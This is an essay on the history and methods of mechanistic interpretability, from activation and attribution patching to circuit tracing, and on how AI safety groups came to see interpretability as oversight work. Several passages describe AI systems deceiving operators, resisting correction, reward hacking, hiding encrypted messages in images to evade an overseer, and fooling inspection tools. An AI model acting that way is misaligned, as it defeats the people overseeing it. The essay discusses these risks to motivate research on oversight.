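In 2021, researchers who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic gave the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability, in a report on language models. They compared their work to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. As more people adopted the name, its meaning became less precise. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses, two of which describe methods. The narrow technical sense requires research to discover causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad one includes any study of a model's activations or weights. The other two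 uses describe people, since "mechanistic" can refer to work from a particular community or to all interpretability research.

How much of mechanistic interpretability existed before 2018 depends a lot on the definition. Network dissection easily meets the broad technical definition because it measures what units inside the network respond to, but its labels only record that a unit's activations overlap with a concept, which is not enough for the narrow definition. Much recent work doesn't meet the narrow definition either.

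Counting papers that use the name can't settle the question either. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched a large database for papers that mentioned both mechanistic interpretability and machine learning. They found only isolated papers from 2010 to 2022 and 23 from 2024. They explain that such searches miss research published on blogs, as well as relevant papers that never use the term.

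### The dispute over credit

In his 2023 essays, Stephen Casper argued that AI safety researchers working on mechanistic interpretability had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of work. One of his examples is superposition. Researchers who study disentanglement had long tried to train networks in which each unit represents one property, and they called units that mix several properties entangled. Language researchers had a similar problem with polysemy, where one word has several meanings. The list of numbers that represents "bank" may mix the riverside meaning with the financial one.

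Olah and colleagues had acknowledged much of this three years earlier. They wrote that separating the meanings of polysemantic units is essentially the problem that disentanglement research studies, but that this research mostly dealt with already known features in generative models. In a trained classifier, nobody has a list of the features in advance.

The superposition hypothesis also offers a reason why units mix several properties, whereas the term "entangled" only describes the mixing. The proposed cause is that the network represents more features than it has units, and the hypothesis predicts that rarer features will lead to more mixing. Researchers tested this in toy models by making the features rarer, and the prediction held. Casper's charge is therefore fair for the observation that units have several meanings, which others had reported under other names, but less fair for the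 hypothesis about the cause. Some of the related mathematics was also old. Olah says that superposition is deeply connected to compressed sensing, a field that studies how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has components.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had a different complaint, that their earlier work was being overlooked. They had been examining language networks for years when the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected their public reactions to later papers. Yonatan Belinkov said that one paper ignored about five years of closely related work, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was time to "reinvent probing again". (Probing means training a simple classifier on a layer's activations to find out what information they contain.) A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed activation patching to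 a 2022 paper, although the technique had first been used on neural networks two years earlier.

Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the mechanistic approach crucial and new in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, but a direct continuation of existing work in language research. Both come from the NLP side, so they have a stake in the dispute, though their judgment about computer vision gives the mechanistic side considerable credit.

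Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that mechanistic researchers reply that their detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight into how models behave. Induction heads are a good example. An attention head is part of a language model that moves information from one position in a text to another. NLP researchers had already described what individual heads attend to. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues explained how two kinds of head work together. Given the text "ABABA", one head finds an earlier "A" and uses information from the other head to predict that "B" comes next. Even Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that this explanation went beyond the earlier studies of single heads.

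Barez and colleagues take the widest view of the field's history. They include Hinton's work from 1986, a 1991 study by Jeffrey Elman of how a recurrent network's activations change from word to word, the extraction of automata in the 1990s, Zeiler and Fergus, and the 2015 study of recurrent networks. They call the later *Distill* papers on feature visualization and circuits the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability. Saphra is one of the co-authors, so this account is not independent of hers. Barez and colleagues also judge the older papers by their resemblance to current work, although the earlier researchers had other goals. But the wide view is a useful correction, because someone who begins the history in 2020 could easily conclude, wrongly, that nobody had found meaningful units in a network before then.

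The table compares the earliest clear statement of each idea in this literature with what researchers have added since.

| Idea | Earliest clear statement | What was added from 2018 on |
|---|---|---|
| Units with recognizable meanings | Hinton, 1986; for ImageNet classifiers, Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | Evidence from the weights that build a unit and from the later units that use it |
| A hierarchy from edges to objects | Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | Circuits that show how one level builds the next |
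| One concept spread over several units | Hinton and colleagues, 1986 | The superposition hypothesis and its tests in toy models |
| Units that respond to unrelated things | Reports from 2015 and 2016 | Sparse autoencoders that try to separate the meanings |
| Similar features in different networks | *Convergent learning*, 2015 | The proposal to compare features and circuits as well as correlations |
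| Recovering a network's procedure | Giles and colleagues, 1992 | Procedures described in terms of features and the weights between them |
| Tests that change the network's internals | Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, by removing layers and retraining | Switching off single units in a trained network, and activation patching |

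## Which of the early calculations are still used inside today's interpretability tools?

Activation patching dates from 2020, but researchers often estimate its results with a gradient calculation that was already in use in 2017. Early attribution methods used this calculation to divide a class score among the pixels of a photograph. Researchers now use it to divide a network's output among its internal activations and the connections between them.

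Most of the newer work is on language models. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Its attention heads move information between positions in the text, and its MLP layers are blocks of ordinary units. At each position, these parts add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later parts take as input.

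Researchers can still attribute a language model's output to its input, with tokens in place of pixels. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a lesson from an interpretability course, teaches saliency maps and integrated gradients for this purpose. According to the lesson, the results show what input the model used but not how the model processed it. Studying the processing requires attributing the output to the model's internal parts.

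### Copying an activation from one run to another

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains activation patching with two sentences. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In the second sentence, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". If copying an activation from the first run into the second raises the score for "Mary" relative to "John", that activation carries information about who should get the bag.

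Nanda did this for the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, the information was at the name of the person giving the bag. Around layers 7 and 8, it moved to the last word of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. A saliency map could not have shown this move, although it could have marked the giver's name.

The replacement value comes from a very similar sentence, so the model really does produce it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) cites advice against setting activations to zero instead, because zero may lie outside the normal range and break the model even when the activation is unimportant. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to deleting pixels for a similar reason.

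The result still depends on the choice of sentences. Nanda's two sentences differ only in who gives the bag, so the experiment can't show how the model knows that a name should come next. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call the technique standard but report little consensus on how to apply it.

Activation patching is also slow, because every replacement needs its own run. Testing every connection between the attention heads, MLP layers, input and output of GPT-2 small takes 32,491 runs. The larger GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each head at each position of a 100-token text takes 120,000 runs.

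### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Nanda's faster alternative, attribution patching, estimates the effect of changing an activation from a_old to a_new as

change in output ≈ (a_new − a_old) × ∂(output)/∂a,

where the gradient is computed at a_old. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so the program needs only that pass and one forward run per sentence. For the heads in GPT-2 XL, Nanda puts the saving at a factor of about 30,000.

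Hanna and colleagues point out that this is essentially the formula Shrikumar and colleagues used in 2017 to attribute an output to inputs, with the second sentence as the baseline. Choosing a baseline is easier for sentences than for photographs. For example, researchers studying how a model handles singular and plural can compare "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet".

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the estimate to connections and reported that it beat all existing automated methods for finding circuits. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Nanda found that it worked decently for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, but badly for the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to find candidates to check with real patching. Missing an important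 activation is then worse than a false alarm, because the check can only catch false alarms. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of cases where attribution patching misses important activations, and proposed a version that corrects for them.

Saturation, the fault that integrated gradients was designed to fix, causes the same kind of miss. If the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a) and the program changes a from 2 to 0, the output falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 2 is zero.

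| Calculation | Gradient | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Not needed | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Attribution patching | 0, at a = 2 | −2 × 0 = 0 |
| Average along the path from 2 to 0 | 0.5 | −2 × 0.5 = −1 |

Attribution patching overestimates the effect in the opposite direction. Changing a from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 2. Averaging the gradient along the path corrects this error too.

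### Integrated gradients inside the network

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) averaged gradients in this way for features that sparse autoencoders had extracted from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Their program computes the gradient at ten evenly spaced values of each feature's activation, which in the example are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. Software normally treats the slope at the corner, a = 1, as zero, so the gradient is 1 at the first five values and 0 at the other five, and the average is 0.5.

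Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features. It underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where averaging "significantly" improved the estimates. Marks and colleagues show this by plotting estimated against actual effects for 30 inputs, but they don't quantify the improvement. Averaging also takes more computation, because the program has to work through the layers one after another.

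They then used the estimates to correct a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. Gender always matched profession in its training biographies, so it had largely learned to predict gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its predictions matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4%. The researchers inspected the features with the largest estimated effects and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. This is better evidence of usefulness than most saliency maps have, because the attributions led to a measurable improvement in the classifier.

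Hanna and colleagues combined integrated gradients with attribution patching for connections in a method called EAP-IG. It runs the model on five blends of the numbers that represent the two sentences and averages the gradients, instead of changing one activation at a time. They judged the resulting circuits by faithfulness, which they measured by replacing the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from the second sentence. A score of 1 means the model performs the task as well as before, and 0 means it does no better than on the second sentence.

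| Task for GPT-2 small | Faithfulness with plain attribution patching and with EAP-IG |
|---|---|
| Complete a year later than a given one | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher for small circuits |
| Name the country of a capital city | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher |
| Make a verb agree with its subject | Plain circuits completely unfaithful below 1,000 connections; EAP-IG far better |
| Decide who received the bag | Both level off at 0.6, while real patching passes 0.8 |

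On the verb task, plain attribution patching had missed the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which the model needs.

The reason for the improvement is less clear than the worked example suggests. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with those from real patching (above 0.8 on every task), and it was better at picking out the few most important connections, but it did not consistently estimate the effect of each connection with less error. Averaging the gradients for the two original sentences worked about as well on every task except verb agreement, so much of the benefit may come from using any gradient outside the flat region rather than from following the whole path. In the worked example, that average is also 0.5, which gives the correct answer of −1. But if a started at 4 instead of 2, the average would still be 0.5 and the estimate would be −2, twice the true effect.

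*Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, a paper from April 2026, still uses EAP-IG to find the connections behind a language model's behaviour before editing what the model knows. It gives saturation as the reason for not using the plain gradient. For the same problem, Bau Lab suggests EAP-GP, which adapts the path to avoid flat regions, much as researchers had done earlier for photographs.

### Making the connections linear

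*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) handles nonlinear steps by removing most of them from the calculation. It builds an attribution graph for a single text, in which the nodes are mainly features and the connections show how much each feature contributes to later ones.

The MLP layers are the first obstacle because, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a feature is typically a combination of very many units, each with its own nonlinear step. A transcoder avoids this by learning to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues trained a version whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers, and replaced the original layers with it.

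They then froze two other nonlinear parts. An attention head takes a proportion of its information from each earlier position, and normalization steps divide activations by a number. The proportions and divisors normally depend on the text, but the program records them in an ordinary run and treats them as constants. If a head's proportion for a value v is fixed at 0.8, its output is 0.8v, so doubling v doubles the output.

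With these parts fixed, the contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the paths that lead directly from s to t. Suppose two features with activations of 2 and 3 feed a third with weights of 1.5 and −0.5. They contribute 3 and −1.5, so the third feature receives 1.5, to which it then applies its own threshold. Since w is also the gradient with the frozen parts held constant, this is gradient times input. That formula failed for deep networks because their gradients change from point to point. Here each direct connection has a constant gradient, so saturation can't occur and the contributions add up exactly.

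In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the attention heads draw information from. The method can't show this because it holds the attention proportions fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between words but doesn't explain why.

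The graph also describes a substitute for the model. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the substitute predicted the same next token as the model on 50% of test texts, excluding the easiest ones. For a single text, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but the substitute may still compute its output differently. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which is also how Simonyan and colleagues described saliency maps. Ameisen's team tested the graphs by changing features in the original model, and the effects were mostly consistent with the graphs.

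With *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for making such graphs of publicly available models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues treats circuit discovery with substitute models as one of the field's current methods.

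### From a list of concepts to written labels

Readers of an attribution graph need to know what its features represent. Network dissection chose labels from a fixed list of concepts. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, and no set of labeled examples covers that many.

Researchers therefore have a language model write the labels. It reads passages in which a feature is active and proposes a description, such as "words about nursing". To score the description, researchers have a model that sees only the description predict where the feature will be active in new passages, then compare the predictions with the real activations. Suppose the feature is active on 10 words and the model predicts 12, of which 8 are right. Dissection's formula, intersection over union, would give 8/14, or 0.57. Researchers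 often use a correlation instead, which also accounts for how strongly the feature responds.

This procedure keeps dissection's central idea, that a label should predict a unit's activations, but removes the limit of a fixed vocabulary. A feature with a clear meaning can still score low if the labelling model describes it poorly or predicts its activations badly.

Barez and colleagues list automated interpretability among six current research orientations and devote a section to combining it with human analysis. They also cover newer methods in which a language model describes an intermediate activation directly in words.

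Hanna and colleagues used intersection over union for a different purpose, to measure how many parts two circuits share. They found that overlap can be misleading, as it could be in network dissection. For the bag task, the smallest circuit that plain attribution patching found with at least 90% of the parts in a hand-made circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

### From image patches to example panels

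Zeiler and Fergus printed the nine image patches that activated a unit most strongly. Researchers now show the same kind of evidence for language-model features in panels of text. The panels that Marks and colleagues used show the tokens that activated the feature most, then the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the feature off, and then example passages shaded darker where the feature was more active.

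The second part matters because it shows how the feature affects the model's output. One feature in the profession classifier was active on words about women in women's biographies and also promoted "husband" and "née". The researchers judged that it was about gender and removed it.

Marks and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how interpretable such panels were. Randomly chosen units averaged 32.6, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8. The 30 features with the largest estimated effects in the profession task averaged 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have given different ratings. The raters also tended to label features by topic and overlook grammar, for example writing "text about politics" for a feature that might detect plural nouns. People interpreting image patches could make a similar mistake when the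 patches shared both an object and a texture.

### Methods with no descendant in these tools

These tools have no equivalent of the special rectifier rules in the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation, which hide the units that lower an output. Hanna et al. and Marks et al. instead rank parts by the size of their effect, whatever its sign, so parts that work against the model's answer stay in the circuit.

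Activation maximization has no counterpart here either, although the Circuits researchers relied on it for image classifiers in 2020. The panels use real text instead of synthetic inputs, probably because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. A program can blend the numbers that represent "key" and "keys", as EAP-IG does, but the result isn't a word. Attribution can still use the blend because it needs only the gradient at that point, but an input meant to show what a feature responds to is useful only if a person can read it.

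## What did the AI risk community write about these methods from 2013 to 2020?

While vision researchers developed these methods, the AI risk community wrote blog posts and research agendas about how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI's main theoretical agenda left interpretability out, but two agendas from 2016 cited saliency maps, deconvolutional networks and DeepDream. For several more years, though, nobody in the community published a detailed explanation of how such research could make AI safer.

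### A blog post from August 2013

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* appeared on 25 August 2013, about three months before Zeiler and Fergus published their deconvolutional pictures. It discusses how engineers can check that a system will behave as intended. Testing from the outside gives them some confidence, but they have more ways to check the system if they can also see how it works.

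A MIRI post noted that many of the most useful AI methods, including deep learning, are among the least transparent. It quoted Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, who warned that with a complicated neural network, it "may prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" the algorithm reached its judgment. They considered decision trees and Bayesian networks easier to understand.

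MIRI presented all this as a common view, not a settled conclusion. The announcement, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the AI risk community write. Its writer hoped to start a discussion of which parts of the view were wrong or didn't apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The AI risk community was already discussing opaque neural networks in 2013, but the post mostly treats transparency as something engineers get by choosing one kind of system over another. It mentions in passing that some people were trying to make statistical methods more transparent, which is closer to what Zeiler and Fergus were about to do.

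Two months later, Yudkowsky doubted that an opaque system could be made safe after it was built. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he imagined starting with a "powerful cognitive engine, built of arbitrary stuff" and getting a friendly AI out of it. He accepted that this might be possible, but he knew of no technique for it and wasn't counting on one.

### MIRI's 2014 agenda

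MIRI announced its first technical agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), on 23 December 2014. It describes six topics. Three are about how an AI system should model a world that it is part of, make decisions, and reason about logical facts it hasn't worked out. The other three are about how it could reason about successors smarter than itself, accept correction from its operators, and learn what people value.

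Soares and Fallenstein do not discuss interpretability or any of the five early methods, three of which existed by then. They rely heavily on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, including for the argument that a superintelligent system would by default have reasons to deceive its operators and resist changes to its design.

They may have known about the research and still left it out. They chose topics that were tractable, specific to alignment, neglected by other researchers, and unsafe to leave to future AI systems. Computer vision was their example of a field that intelligent systems would have their own reasons to improve. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" for reliable software but left it out too, mainly because many people were already working on it. They could have left out interpretability for the same reason.

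Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand precisely what problem an AI system should solve and why a practical system would solve it. They thought theorists could start on the first question immediately, but the second had to wait until people were building smarter-than-human systems. Explaining a trained network mostly addresses the second question.

In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, people train an AI system on observations of happy humans, labelled "good", and suffering humans, labelled "bad". The simplest rule that fits these labels may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, so the system might build large numbers of smiling puppets. Six months later, Google's visualizations showed dumbbells with arms attached, which suggested a similar fault, in which the training data had not separated an object from what usually appears with it. Soares and Fallenstein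 wanted the system to detect ambiguities in its training data and ask its operators about them. They did not propose that people examine what the system had learned.

In July 2016, MIRI added a note to its 2014 post *Our new technical research agenda overview* about the agenda's new title, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI changed the title to distinguish this agenda from a second one, on machine learning. The retitled version still had no section on transparency.

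### One line in "Concrete Problems"

The paper that did most to connect AI risk with ordinary machine learning came out in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe five research problems about accidents, by which they mean unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed AI systems. They illustrate the problems with an office-cleaning robot:

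- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** it covers messes instead of cleaning them up.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must learn to keep stray phones and throw out sweet wrappers, although people can't check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** it must not learn about mops by putting a wet one in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it uses methods on a factory floor that were safe only in an office.

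Transparency appears near the end in a list of related problems, alongside privacy, fairness, security, abuse and policy, rather than as one of the five. Its entry is a single question, "How can we understand what complicated ML systems are doing?", with four references. One is a 2015 essay by Olah on visualizing a network's representations. The other three are the Google post that led to DeepDream, the study by Yosinski and colleagues, and the work on learned generators. All three use activation maximization or something close to it. The reference list doesn't include Simonyan and colleagues or Zeiler and Fergus.

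It is odd that transparency got so little space, because Olah was a lead author who already knew these methods and had co-written two of the four references. Amodei and colleagues called research on the related problems urgent and promising, and expected it to overlap with their own. But they didn't develop transparency into a safety problem with proposed experiments, as they did for five other problems.

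"Concrete Problems" also said that the Future of Humanity Institute had studied how future AI systems might learn or carry out humanity's preferences, and that MIRI had studied the safety of very advanced AI more philosophically, but that neither had focused much on applications to modern machine learning. It cited a 2015 open letter on research priorities, with 8,600 signatures, and a longer list of priorities from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which it described as covering several topics and discussing accidents only briefly. The Future of Life Institute also funded safety research, and one of its 2015 grants supported Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems". Some money was therefore available for AI safety work in 2015, though the grant isn't evidence that any of it paid for interpretability.

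### Informed oversight

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the machine learning agenda on 27 July 2016. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a 2016 talk, justifies this second agenda by arguing that future general AI systems might plausibly share many qualities with present machine learning, so someone should study how to make such systems behave as intended.

The agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor and three co-authors, 2016) describes eight topics. It discusses transparency under the third, informed oversight, which Christiano had described in a post that April. The problem is that a person may be unable to judge an AI system's work, even if the person is more intelligent than the system, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. For example, a system trained to write novels might copy an old one and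 reword it so that a text search finds no match.

Their second example involves a system that draws pictures of cats and hides messages in them. A picture stores brightness as numbers, and changing one from 200 to 201 is invisible, so the last binary digit of each number can carry part of a message. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such numbers, enough for about 18,800 characters of text. If the system encrypts the message, the last digits look random, as they would in a picture with no message. An overseer that has only the pictures can't tell the difference, however intelligent it is.

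An overseer who could see how the system chose those digits might do better. Taylor and her co-authors therefore reviewed research on transparency, which they hoped would let an overseer evaluate a system's internal reasons as well as its decisions. They cited Simonyan and colleagues, Zeiler and Fergus, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion work as preliminary techniques for understanding what networks represent.

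They were less confident about what they called black-box methods, which describe how the output depends on the input, and doubted that these would scale to highly capable systems. They included the 2010 gradient method of Baehrens and colleagues in this group, but put the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues in a different one. The two calculations are nearly the same, and Simonyan and colleagues had named the 2010 method as a forerunner of their own. The doubt about black-box methods should therefore apply to saliency maps too.

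Taylor and her co-authors called transparency "a good first step" towards overseeing complex AI. But they pointed out that no existing work dealt with a system that might manipulate its supervisors. They also asked what guarantees would justify confidence in an overseer's assessment. Their suggestions for future research did not build on the visualization methods. They discussed Christiano's proposal to train a system to produce a report along with each action. A system that wrote a novel, for example, might list the books it had copied.

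An undated LessWrong wiki entry on the same problem, *informed oversight*, adds the further reservation that an overseer who can see a system's thought processes must still understand something about how the system thinks. The writer would have preferred a solution that needs only weak assumptions about how the system thinks. Circuits research later set out to provide that understanding for image classifiers.

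MIRI saw a fair amount of overlap between its two agendas and "Concrete Problems". But the machine learning agenda didn't last long. According to *Agent foundations*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, MIRI cancelled it when two of its authors, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, left.

### Pessimism about black boxes, and a citation in return

Some people in and around the AI risk community thought neural networks were hopelessly opaque, and others disagreed. In February 2017, Bayesian Investor's *neural networks are rather transparent* collected examples of the first view, which the blogger considered a possibly important confusion. In one, from a MIRI forum, a writer warned that using a neural network for mathematics would just hide the difficult questions inside a black box. In another, from the blog *SlateStarCodex*, an imagined prisoner asks why he was denied parole and learns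 that the reason is "impossible to find out even in principle".

Interpretability researchers were also reading the safety literature. The first paragraph of *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) cites "Concrete Problems" as work on safety. The same sentence cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but on discrimination, not catastrophic risk.

Two of Doshi-Velez and Kim's reasons for wanting interpretability resemble arguments in "Concrete Problems". First, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so testing can't be complete. Second, a system may pursue an incomplete version of the real goal. For instance, a clinical system might choose the best drug for controlling cholesterol without considering whether patients will take it. An explanation could reveal the mistake. Both arguments also apply to advanced AI, but Doshi-Velez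 and Kim were writing about cars, clinics and loans.

They also reported that a Google Scholar search found more than 20,000 publications from the previous five years related to interpretability in machine learning. This count is very broad, but it suggests that interpretability would have fit poorly with MIRI's 2014 rule of choosing topics that few others were studying.

### Giving feedback on a network's reasons

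In 2018, "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", which Olah co-wrote, included a passage on how interpretability could help to train safer systems. Evan Hubinger quoted it at length in a November 2019 LessWrong post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. The passage considers training with human feedback, in which people judge a system's outputs and training favours the ones they prefer. A serious fault can survive this process if it rarely affects the outputs that people see. Olah and his co-authors suggested letting people judge the system's reasons as well.

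Suppose every training X-ray of a sick patient comes from one hospital and carries its stamp. A network can label all the training images correctly by looking for the stamp. People who check only its labels will find no mistakes to correct. But if a tool shows them that the network relies on the stamp, they can penalize that reliance during training.

The passage also contains a warning that training a model to look right in the interface may produce one that fools its inspectors. In the example, the penalty disappears whether the network ignores the stamp or uses it in a way the tool doesn't show. Geirhos and colleagues later showed that people can deliberately build a network with misleading visualizations, but they did not show that training would produce one by itself.

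By 2019, OpenAI was also presenting this research as safety work. In a post on activation atlases, which visualize combinations of many units, OpenAI called the collaboration behind them "safety-relevant research" and invited readers to apply for jobs. It said the atlases could help people audit networks before using them in high-stakes settings. One atlas suggested that a classifier used noodles as evidence that a pan was a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a photograph of a frying pan fooled the classifier 45% of the time. This is better evidence than the dumbbell pictures because the researchers tested their explanation by changing photographs.

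### Four ways interpretability might help

Hubinger's post gives the fullest account from this period of why interpretability might matter for safety. He based it on long conversations with Olah, who led OpenAI's Clarity team at the time, but stresses that it is his own interpretation of Olah's views. He lists four ways that interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance.

The first is **auditing**, in which researchers inspect a system before releasing it and start again if it has learned something dangerous. The Clarity team practised with a game in which one researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another must work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The later trojan test by Casper and colleagues was easier because the photographs contained the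 triggers, but the attribution methods they tried often failed it.

The second is **deliberate design**. Researchers who understand why a network works can improve it on purpose instead of trying many designs and keeping the best. Olah compared this to building bridges. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they notice when one is missing. Zeiler and Fergus had a similar purpose in 2013, when they used visualizations to redesign the first layer of a classifier.

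The third is **feedback on reasoning**, as in the X-ray example. Hubinger thought it could greatly help with informed oversight, the problem MIRI had discussed in 2016.

The last is to use AI as a **microscope**. People would train a network to make predictions, then study what it had learned and act on that knowledge themselves, instead of building a system that acts in the world. A translation program, for example, must contain a lot of knowledge about languages, and a microscope would let people read that knowledge. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act on their own, so he put most of his hope in the other three.

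According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in the AI safety community was that he believed very strong interpretability was possible at all. He imagined translating a whole network into code that people can understand, even if that code were as long as the Linux kernel.

Olah also expected networks to become easier to understand as they improved, at least until about human level. He thought weak networks use muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for clear ones. For example, he had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet. Network dissection had also ranked InceptionV1 above AlexNet, but a comparison of a few image classifiers is weak evidence about AGI. Beyond human level, Olah expected the concepts to remain clear but become alien to people.

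The post also discusses two problems. Auditing works only as long as the system isn't actively deceiving the tools, which is close to the concern in MIRI's 2016 agenda. Understanding networks better would also probably speed up the development of more powerful ones. Olah agreed that this was a real drawback, but thought the benefits would probably outweigh it.

### From first mentions to a research programme

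By 2020, the community regularly discussed interpretability. In January, a review of alignment research from 2018 and 2019 linked to Hubinger's post. In March, a post about "Zoom In", the first article of the Circuits programme, appeared on the same forum. That year, a long agenda on AI's risk to human survival put transparency and explainability first among its research directions.

| Date | Document | Treatment of interpretability | Early methods cited or used |
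|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | MIRI, post on transparency | Valuable for checking systems, but lacking in deep learning | Four of the five did not exist yet |
| December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | No mention | None |
| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | One line among related problems | Activation maximization |
| July 2016 | Taylor and co-authors | A hope for informed oversight | Saliency maps, deconvolutional visualization |
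| 2018 | "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" | A proposal for training with feedback on reasons | Activation maximization |
| By 2019 | OpenAI, activation atlases | Staffed research, described as relevant to safety | Activation maximization |
| November 2019 | *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* | Four ways to improve safety, and a team working on them | Activation maximization |
| March 2020 | "Zoom In" | Staffed research on circuits | Activation maximization |

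Integrated gradients and network dissection did not exist until 2017, so the two agendas from the summer of 2016 cited work on all three of the early methods then available. Saliency maps and deconvolutional pictures were about two and a half years old, which was not a long delay for a small community that had mostly been studying other things. Activation maximization was seven years old, though its best-known pictures were only a year old.

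The longer delay came after these mentions, with more than three years between "Concrete Problems" and Hubinger's post, although Olah was involved in both. Part of this delay may have been in writing ideas down rather than in thinking of them. Hubinger said that little of Olah's thinking on the subject had been written down before, and Taylor and her co-authors had thanked Olah in 2016 for helping to inspire their research directions. But Hubinger doubted that many others in the community could see the problem from Olah's point of view, so the ideas had probably not spread far in conversation either.

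Staff and funding also came at different times. Olah, a researcher concerned with AI safety, was already working on visualization at Google in 2015, well before OpenAI described such work as relevant to safety. Dedicated grants are harder to find in the documents from before 2020. By November 2021, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, had requested interpretability proposals, and forum members were discussing the request.

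## Why did it take the AI risk community years to count this research as alignment work?

Two research agendas on AI risk cited early visualization methods in the summer of 2016, but the AI risk community did not regularly discuss interpretability as a way to make advanced AI safe until about 2019. Participants and critics have blamed the delay on mistaken beliefs about advanced AI, the way the community was organized, and the weaknesses of the tools. Much of their testimony dates from 2019 or later, when they already knew how deep learning had turned out, so their memories of what people used to think may be unreliable.

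### An AI whose goal is written down

MIRI's early theory was largely about idealized rational agents. Such an agent has a utility function U, which gives every outcome a number, and it chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a. Suppose one action leads to an outcome worth 10 for certain, and another has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 30 and otherwise gives nothing. The expected utilities are 10 and 15, so the agent takes the gamble. Anyone who knows the probabilities and utilities can predict this without knowing how the machine does the sum. On this picture, the hard part of safety is choosing U, and an image of what one unit responds to doesn't help. But nobody writes down the goal of a trained network, so people who want to know what it is may have to look inside.

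In about 2021, a critic said online that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost. A MIRI staff member agreed in two respects. First, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had not expected neural networks to matter much. He thought some approach other than neural networks or the hand-written rules of older AI would reach milestones such as mastering Go. Second, MIRI believed that deep learning systems could not be aligned, so it looked for kinds of AI that would be easier to align. It expected this search to fail but thought it was worth trying.

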